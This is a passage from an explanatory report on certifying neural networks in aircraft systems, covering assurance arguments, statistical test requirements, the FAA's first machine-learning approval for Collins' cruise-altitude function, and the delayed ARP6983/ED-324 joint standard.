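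That requirement does not cover two networks that give the same wrong answer. Suppose each network is wrong on one picture in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on one picture in a million. If a tenth of each network's mistakes came from something that misleads all of them, such as glare on a wet runway, both would be wrong on at least one picture in 10,000. An announcement also helps little on an aircraft where nobody can take over, unless the system takes some further action.

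GE describes the use of three subsystems as a simple example and does not claim to have shown that the system is safe. It wrote the argument without gathering the evidence for each premise, and Paul and colleagues say that several hard questions must be answered before anyone can rigorously validate its effectiveness.

### What would establish two of the premises

One premise is that the qualification data represent the conditions of use. GE trained the battery monitor's networks on data from NASA laboratory tests of four lithium-ion batteries. For the network that estimates charge, the team used data from one battery for training and tested the network on the other three. To establish the premise for real aircraft, engineers could record the temperature, load and age of recorder batteries in service and check that the qualification data cover the same ranges.

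They would also need to test enough batteries, counting each battery once however many readings it provides. If the network did well on three batteries chosen at random, it could still do badly on up to 63 per cent of all batteries, at 95 per cent confidence, because a network that bad would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing well on all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take about 60 randomly chosen batteries without a bad result.

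Someone would still have to decide whether 5 per cent is acceptable and whether 60 batteries from one factory are enough. In GE's plan for the battery monitor, "a reviewer" makes that decision without a threshold. For the runway system, the team wants customers, engineers and regulators to agree on the operating conditions first. That brings in more knowledge, but it also means the regulator helps define the conditions it will use to judge the evidence.

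The other premise is that the safety assessment has identified every harmful failure condition. Evidence cannot prove this, though a single new failure can disprove it. Paul and colleagues concede that a mathematical proof is hard to obtain for real-world systems. Reviewers can compare the assessment with published lists of the ways networks fail, or use automated tests to search for other failures.

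They could estimate how many failure conditions are missing by asking two teams to search separately. Suppose one team finds 20, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all failure conditions, there are 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25 in total. Together the teams found 23, so about two are missing.

This estimate assumes that the teams overlook failures independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the true number will be higher. A second team from the same industry might have shared Boeing's assumptions about pilots and missed the problem with MCAS too.

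### Whether a written argument improves the decision

A well-organised argument can make a weak judgement look stronger than it is. Rushby had already pointed to the worthless safety case for the Nimrod. GE's diagrams use similar boxes for the premise that the constituent passes its tests and the premise that the assessment found every failure mode, though the second is far harder to establish.

Small doubts about individual premises also add up. If a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each of the nine premises for the battery monitor, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all nine are true is 0.95⁹, or about 63 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure of all nine, the reviewer would need to be nearly 99 per cent sure of each. A false premise does not always make a product dangerous, so 63 per cent is not the chance that the monitor is safe. But a reviewer who approves the premises one at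 a time may feel much more confident than the evidence justifies.

Daw and Holloway expect arguments to still require judgement. An established standard sets the objectives, and applicants and authorities agree on how to meet them. For new technology, there is no agreement yet on the objectives, so applicants must propose them and explain why they are enough. Reviewers then have something specific to challenge. For this reason, Daw and Holloway oppose automating the arguments before people understand what good reasoning about the technology looks like. GE, by contrast, has already encoded its requirements and hazards so that a software tool can assemble an argument from them.

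The battery example supports their case, because anyone who reads the premise about data can ask why four laboratory batteries should represent a fleet. It is less clear that arguments lead to better approvals. Daw and Holloway list 14 case studies, five of them involving AI, but these mainly test whether engineers can write the arguments. Researchers could also test the readers by planting a false premise in an argument and counting how many certifiers find it, much as others have proposed planting faults in code.

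Authorities may also find it hard to reuse an argument they have accepted. In *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, Späth, Varchev and colleagues (2025) applied the Overarching Properties to three aviation uses of machine learning. They found that the strategies had some features in common but differed with the technology and its use. That is a reason to write a separate argument for each product, which certifiers must then judge largely from scratch.

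### The evidence NASA asks for

In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list what NASA's researchers consider the minimum evidence for a machine learning constituent. Much of the list, including a further check after developers convert the model for the aircraft, resembles EASA's objectives for requirements, data and performance. The researchers also recommend that developers justify their choice of model and training algorithm.

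The model must also be robust, a word that existing guidance defines in several ways. NASA's team proposes defining a robust model as one that keeps its intended behaviour when its input changes within set bounds. Someone has to choose those bounds. For example, a network that reads airport signs should probably read them correctly at a tilt of 5 degrees, but an engineer would have to decide whether it must also do so at 30 degrees.

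Agogino and colleagues do not say how much evidence is sufficient at each level of criticality, which they leave for a later edition. They also note that measures of a model's performance do not "readily relate to safety objectives". An accuracy of 90 per cent might be ample for one system and disastrous for another. Pai, a member of the team, took up that problem the following year.

### From a safety target to a miss rate

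Since the 1980s, engineers have left software out of the calculations that check a system against its permitted failure rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) includes a figure for a neural network in such a calculation. Its example, taken from earlier work by Dmitriev and colleagues, is a system that uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect "No Entry" signs and warns the crew if they approach one.

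The pilots are already watching for signs, so a missing warning is a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The engineers divide this limit among the parts that could cause the failure. Assuming a four-hour flight, they allot 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to the network and its supporting software. They also assume an average of two signs per flight, so they halve that figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000.

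The system must recognise a sign early enough for the aircraft to stop. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the three seconds that the engineers allow for the pilot to react, and another 20 metres while braking. If the camera can first detect the sign at 85 metres, that leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the system to recognise it. The system takes 12 pictures in that time and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six.

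Let p be the chance that the network misses the sign in one picture. If the 12 results are independent, the chance of exactly i misses is the number of ways to choose i pictures from 12, written C(12, i), multiplied by pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ. Adding up the cases that lead to failure gives:

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

With p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the whole sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Other miss rates give very different results:

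| Pictures in which the network misses the sign | Chance that the system fails to confirm the sign |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 1 in 2 million |
| 10% | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 12.4% | About 1 in 5,000 (the limit) |
| 15% | About 1 in 1,500 |
| 20% | About 1 in 260 |

Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10 per cent, which leaves some margin below 12.4 per cent. This target follows from the hazard assessment, whereas the precision figure for Dmitriev and colleagues' first sign classifier was arbitrary.

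### Choices behind the numbers

The calculation still depends on several judgements, including how many detections are needed to confirm a sign. Requiring five instead of six would make missed signs about 15 times rarer at a 10 per cent miss rate. But if the network also detected a nonexistent sign in 5 per cent of pictures, the same change would make false warnings about 17 times more common, and pilots might learn to ignore them. Pai leaves false detections for later work and says that the present requirements are too optimistic because they omit them.

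The size of the test set also depends on a margin that must be chosen, because the safety target does not determine it. Pai allows the measured error rate to differ from the true one by half the gap between 10 and 12.4 per cent, or 1.2 percentage points. To limit the chance of a larger difference to 1 in 1,000, the bound used in EASA's approach requires 26,393 independent pictures. Allowing the whole gap would require about 6,600, and allowing a quarter of it would require about 106,000.

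Another requirement limits the share of missed pictures in a sequence to 18.7 per cent, a figure Pai gets by adding one standard deviation to the average number of misses. If the limit applies to every sequence, a network that exactly meets the 10 per cent target would break it in about 11 per cent of sequences, by missing at least three of the 12 pictures (25 per cent).

Independence matters far more than any of these choices. Suppose one sign in 100 is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 pictures, and that it misses the other signs in about 9 per cent of pictures. Its overall miss rate is still 10 per cent, so it meets the target for single pictures. But the system fails on at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

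If the network missed the sign in 2 per cent of pictures, the same formula would put the chance of seven misses in 12 at about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. On paper, 12 pictures taken within 1.2 seconds would make a network that is wrong once in 50 pictures reliable enough for level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. Pai makes no such claim, but the figure shows how much confidence can come from assuming that the misses are independent. N-version programming also relied on multiplying failure probabilities as if failures were independent.

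Pai accepts that the pictures are not independent, and assumes independence only to set requirements. Developers must then test the system on realistic sequences, and check it against the original limit of one missed sign in 5,000. This answers the objection if they carry out the test. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the limit would take about 15,000 separate encounters without a missed sign. At two signs per flight, that is 7,500 flights, which a fleet could record before anyone relied on the warnings.

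The calculation also lets other engineers find and correct mistakes, which they could not do if they had only a statement that experts considered the network good enough. Pai noticed that the analysts in the earlier safety assessment of the sign system had treated a missing warning as a total loss of the warning function, although the warning can be missing while all the equipment is working. They had also used a less suitable formula and allowed the network to miss up to 19 per cent of pictures.

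Testing alone cannot demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion for the runway system. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on FAA research between 2021 and 2024, therefore covers both verification methods and run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks a system in operation and can switch to a safer backup. The report recommends new standards for AI and more research on real-time monitoring.

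A monitor that can detect wrong answers reduces how much engineers have to assume about the network. In GE's example, the only check of this kind compares the outputs of the three networks. A check against satellite navigation or another independent source of position could catch a mistake that all three cameras share, but engineers would have to judge how often that source fails in the same conditions.

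## 2024–2026: The first US approval and the dispute over a joint standard

In July 2024 the FAA published its plan for approving machine learning on aircraft, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The agency attributed the difficulty of approval to the "absence of engineering principles" in systems that learn their task. Designers can derive a conventional system's detailed requirements from broader ones, but they cannot derive requirements for a network's weights in this way. The FAA also warned that engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance, which they need to do to analyse its possible failures.

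The FAA still expected its regulations to be adequate for frozen models, because they specify required results and leave the method open. Equipment must perform its intended function, and its failures must not create an unacceptable hazard. The FAA lacked an accepted way to show that a neural network met these requirements. It proposed treating the trained model as a mathematical function, which would require new methods, and assessing the code that runs it as ordinary software, using existing methods.

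### Low-risk uses first

The FAA wanted to develop the new methods on real projects, starting with those where a mistake would do the least harm. These could involve experimental aircraft and small drones, for which society accepts more risk than for scheduled flights. The agency thought level D might be appropriate for a small drone, even for a system that could cause a loss of control. On other aircraft, it would start with functions whose failure would be minor and move to more critical ones as experience grew. Each company would agree on an issue paper with the FAA for its project, and the agency would later turn lessons from several projects into general policy.

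The FAA thought that, with focused research, authorities might harmonise methods for highly critical frozen models between 2027 and 2029. It planned a draft policy statement and a draft memo for late 2024 and, for early 2026, papers setting out stable policy on particular uses. It gave no date for an advisory circular.

General policy has been slow to follow. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026), dated 30 March, refers companies that install lithium batteries to policy papers of this type. For machine learning, it says only that companies should coordinate with the agency and may need an issue paper.

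### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

The best-documented project under this plan is Recommended Cruise Level, a function made by Collins Aerospace. It suggests the best cruising altitude, which depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight and the wind. Collins replaced the conventional algorithm, which needs a lot of computing, with a compact neural network that needs much less.

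This gave pilots no new function. Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that the purpose was to test the route to certification, and that the company had worked directly with the FAA for more than a year (Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*). A familiar function suited that purpose because Collins and the FAA could focus on the evidence for the network without also debating what the function should do.

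Collins and the FAA assigned the function to level D because it only makes a recommendation and a pilot always decides. Like Boeing's "major" classification of MCAS, this relies on an assumption about pilots, but a much safer one. A crew considering a change of altitude has time to check the advice against the aircraft's performance limits, and nothing happens if they ignore it. Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly within seconds, while alarms sounded and the nose dropped.

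To start the process, Collins sent the FAA a white paper, whose contents Bezzecchi and colleagues describe. It covered:

- the network's structure, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training process, with its tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

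The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance with the regulations. They recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several technical standard orders (the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment). The FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only one part of a larger piece of software.

This approval covers a method for one network. It does not certify an aircraft, and another company with a different network would need its own agreement. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, give no error rates, dataset sizes or pass marks, so outsiders can tell what kinds of evidence the FAA accepted but not how demanding the FAA was.

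### What the approval can teach about higher levels

The project gave the FAA practice in reviewing datasets and training records, and gave other companies an example to follow. Those lessons should carry over to more critical systems, but the technical evidence may not, because the cruise network has a big advantage over most of the networks that companies want to install.

Its designers already had an algorithm that calculates the right answer. Like the table behind ACAS Xu, the algorithm can supply any number of test cases, and a computer on the ground can spend as long as necessary on each. The FAA's roadmap lists this as one of three typical uses of AI in aviation. The other two are recognising features in an image and perceiving the surroundings, for which no formula gives the right answer.

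Companies want to move on to such uses. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi developer Joby told the same panel that three functions in his company's automation use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Jon Damush of uAvionix recalled that Iris Automation had flown more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train its detection algorithms. If a company flew 17,000 more as an independent test and its system missed nothing, the 3 ÷ n rule would give 95 per cent confidence only that the system missed fewer than about 1 aircraft in 5,700. A company testing a cruise network could calculate 17,000 new cases without any test flights.

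The approval also provides little evidence about rare failures. Level D corresponds to a limit of 10⁻³ failures per flight hour, and about 3,000 hours without a failure are enough to support that limit at 95 per cent confidence. A fleet could fly that many hours in a week and still provide almost no evidence about rates of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹. A clean record at level D therefore does not justify using networks at level B, although starting with low-risk uses is a good way to find out what goes wrong with them.

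### A joint standard that is still a draft

If every project needs its own agreement, companies cannot predict what the FAA will ask for. A published standard would help, and a joint SAE and EUROCAE committee has been working on one, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, since 2019. By December 2023 the committee had reached draft 5B, and about 40 people attended its meeting in Brazil in person while more than a hundred followed online (SAE Update (2024)).

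In August 2025, the committee described draft 7 of the joint standard to the FAA in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The first issue covers only frozen models trained on labelled data, and only up to level C. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems. It leaves out information security and human factors, which separate groups are studying.

Under the draft, engineers first carry out the usual hazard assessment. If the result is level A or B, they cannot use the standard. Otherwise they define the machine learning constituent, which may contain several pieces of software and hardware or be part of one. They then take it through a process close to EASA's W-shaped one. Once they have confirmed that the trained model will keep its performance on the aircraft's computer, they develop the software and hardware under the existing standards, including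 DO-178C. Each step has objectives, and the number a developer must meet depends on how serious a failure would be.

SAE's first ballot on the draft closed on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. A comment may be anything from a spelling correction to a fundamental objection, so the number is mainly a measure of how much work remained. EUROCAE opened its own consultation on 1 August. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

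ED-324 missed the June date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists it among the standards under development. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed it as a draft, with a committee meeting due on 7 December and a target date of 31 December. The result of the second ballot does not appear to be public. Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have recognised the standard, which normally happens after publication. They recognised DO-178C, for example, by citing the finished text in their guidance.

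### The FAA's objection

The joint standard faces another obstacle besides delay. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's emphasis on how developers build a model and would prefer to evaluate the finished model that goes on the aircraft.

Trung Pham, the FAA's chief adviser on AI, explained the reasoning at a workshop in Paris (Pham 2025, in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*). A component's requirements come from the system around it and do not depend on how the developer builds it. In Pham's view, the checks on those requirements should not depend on that either. If a recommended cruise altitude must be within 500 feet of the best altitude, the test is the same for a neural network and for conventional code.

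Pham also assigned responsibility for learning assurance to the makers of the training software, for the model's behaviour to its developers, for the final software to the programmers who install the model, and for the safety of the aircraft to the applicant. EASA uses "learning assurance" much more broadly, to include the data and the trained model. Many developers train networks with general-purpose software whose makers have no role in certification. Under Pham's division, an applicant could expect little assurance from those makers and would have to rely on evidence about the model itself.

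The FAA's position is striking because for four decades the agency approved software largely by checking that developers had followed a process, while critics such as McDermid wanted more evidence about the product. For networks, the FAA now agrees with the critics. It had already proposed in its roadmap that industry write another standard, for validating some frozen models as "black boxes", by their inputs and outputs alone, but it did not name an organisation to do this or set a date.

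### Six characteristics of a trained model

The FAA has told industry which model characteristics it wants to see. Applicants would have to set a requirement for each and provide evidence that the installed system meets it.

As an example of what that might involve, suppose the cruise function's network receives four numbers: the aircraft's weight, the air temperature, the wind and the distance left to fly. Its answer must be within 500 feet of the conventional algorithm's on at least 99 per cent of flights. These details and all the results in the table are invented for illustration, but the definitions are the FAA's, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report them.

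| Characteristic | What it means | Illustrative result for a cruise network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | On 10,000 modelling cases, the average difference from the algorithm is 120 feet |
| Behaviour | The model's outputs, called intended inside the operational design domain and unintended outside it | The domain covers weights from 20 to 40 tonnes, so any recommendation at 42 tonnes is unintended behaviour |
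| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | On 3,000 new cases, 12 recommendations (0.4 per cent) are more than 500 feet out |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output is | The testers are 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.65 per cent |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | An extra 1 per cent of weight lowers the recommendation by about 200 feet |
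| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover the valid input values | There is at least one case for each of 10,000 combinations of inputs |

Unlike expected error, precision measures how well the model performs on the data developers used to build it. A network that had memorised those 10,000 cases would have excellent precision but might do badly on new flights, and comparing the two figures would reveal the problem.

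The confidence figure comes from the 12 errors. If the true rate were 0.65 per cent, the testers would expect about 19.5 errors in 3,000 cases, and they would see 12 or fewer only about 5 per cent of the time. Since 0.65 per cent is below the permitted 1 per cent, the network passes. The FAA's definition is loose enough to cover other things too, such as a score showing how reliable each recommendation is.

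Sensitivity is how much the recommendation changes when the inputs are slightly wrong. If the crew enters a weight that is 2 per cent too low, the recommendation will be about 400 feet too high, even if the network matches the algorithm perfectly.

A simple limit on sensitivity could do harm, though. Suppose the winds make 35,000 and 39,000 feet almost equally good, and 37,000 feet worse than either. A tiny change in the wind should then switch the recommendation by 4,000 feet. A network whose output changes smoothly would recommend 37,000 feet, the worst of the three, for some winds in between. Recognising that the large jump is correct here requires knowledge of flying.

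Data completeness depends on how finely the engineers divide the inputs. Ten bands for each of four inputs give 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. If the conventional algorithm takes a second per case, one computer can cover them all in less than three hours. A network that receives the wind at several altitudes might have nine inputs, which give 10⁹ combinations and would take the same computer about 32 years. Ten bands may also be too few, because a network can go wrong between two cases in the same band.

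Under the FAA's scheme, a network's behaviour is intended if the inputs are inside the domain. If the network recommends 5,000 feet for a long flight at an ordinary weight, most engineers would call that unintended behaviour. The scheme counts it as intended behaviour with a large error, so testers have to find it by sampling. The same is true of the windshear network that gave no warning when the headwind dropped.

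### Which of the six still need judgement

Once the limits are set, two teams could measure precision and expected error independently and agree on the results. Setting the limits takes judgement, but engineers can sometimes derive them from a safety target, as Pai did for airport signs. Sensitivity is also measurable, and engineers can check the cruise network's jumps against the algorithm to see which are right. A vision system has no such reference algorithm, so people have to decide how much its output should change when, say, a shadow crosses the runway.

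The calculated level of confidence depends on a judgement about the sample. If the testers spread their 3,000 cases evenly over the domain, the result describes the domain, not the flights that airlines make. Pham warned about a related problem in the modelling data, where too many examples from one part of the domain can shift the model.

Behaviour and data completeness need the most judgement, because both depend on the operational design domain. This is manageable for the cruise network because its inputs are a few physical quantities, and the aircraft's approved limits already include the range of weights. Ordinary code can check every input and withhold the recommendation if one is out of range. Nobody can write such a check for everything that might appear in front of a camera. Durand told the panel that developers must prove their training data represent the whole domain, including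 weather, lighting and geometry. He called this hard but manageable "with rigor and documentation".

### The committee's case for process objectives

The committee's objectives are meant to secure rigour and documentation. It told the FAA that a systematic process limits development errors and unintended behaviour, and that the rigour is proportionate to the harm a failure could do. Restricting the first issue to frozen models and level C guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. The committee also denied that it neglects performance. The draft sets system-level requirements for performance and data, and the committee described safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

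Some mistakes also cannot be found by examining the finished model. Suppose a network is wrong on 1.2 per cent of new cases, but half of the test cases leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right. Its measured error rate is 0.6 per cent, so it passes a 1 per cent limit that it should fail. An evaluator could find the leak by checking how the team handled its data, but not from the model and the test results alone.

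The FAA could answer that an evaluator should test the model on new data. For the cruise network, the algorithm can produce new cases overnight. For a model that uses camera images, collecting new data might take months of flying, and the evaluator would still need records of the old images to know that the new ones were different. The FAA's own list depends on such records too, because precision and data completeness both refer to the data used to build the model, and nobody can determine them from the installed model alone.

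At the levels where anyone currently proposes to allow networks, the dispute is therefore mostly about emphasis. At level D, testing can provide much of the evidence that a network meets its limit. At level C, only a large fleet already in service could collect enough failure-free hours. At levels A and B, no practical test is long enough, so an authority that distrusts evidence about process would have very little other evidence to rely on. The committee has not yet agreed on guidance for those levels.

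### What EASA and the manufacturers want

EASA has no comparable objection to the draft's approach, which shares much of EASA's terminology. Its main concern is timing, because it wants the standard to support its rulemaking on AI. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will recognise the standard only if it continues to cover both aircraft and air traffic systems, addresses the whole life of a model, and reflects practices from a wide range of companies, with experience from several uses. The committee intended to publish worked examples in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now expects them in mid-2027, after the standard.

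American manufacturers are more concerned about having too many rules. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* call on regulators to assess the whole system rather than regulate the model itself. The association wants new regulations only where existing ones leave gaps, and it considers current certification largely suitable for frozen models. It also argues that a system with machine learning should not have to meet stricter safety requirements than a conventional one with the same risk.

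That last principle is fair as far as the safety target goes, because passengers are no worse off with a network than with conventional software if both fail equally often and with the same effects. But the same evidence may not be enough to show that a network meets that target. A reviewer can read conventional code and trace it to its requirements. A developer who cannot offer that for a network needs to offer something else, and the FAA's six characteristics are one attempt to specify what. The association's members would also save money if regulators asked for less, though so would most companies that help to write standards.

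American and European manufacturers want to avoid having to prove the same thing separately to both authorities. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, warn that separate requirements could make machine learning too expensive to install. They want both authorities to endorse the joint standard when it is ready, run projects together, and accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement. In the meantime, they advise companies to prepare for whichever authority's requirements are stricter.

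A bill before the U.S. Congress may push the FAA towards general policy. It would require the agency to publish a plan to improve the issue paper process, use industry standards as far as safety allows, and create stable policy on subjects the agency chooses. The bipartisan bill mainly concerns air taxis and similar aircraft, and had not passed by August 2026 (Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*). Until a law or a finished standard changes the process, a company that wants to fly a neural network in both the US and Europe has to negotiate an issue paper with the FAA and a certification review item with EASA.
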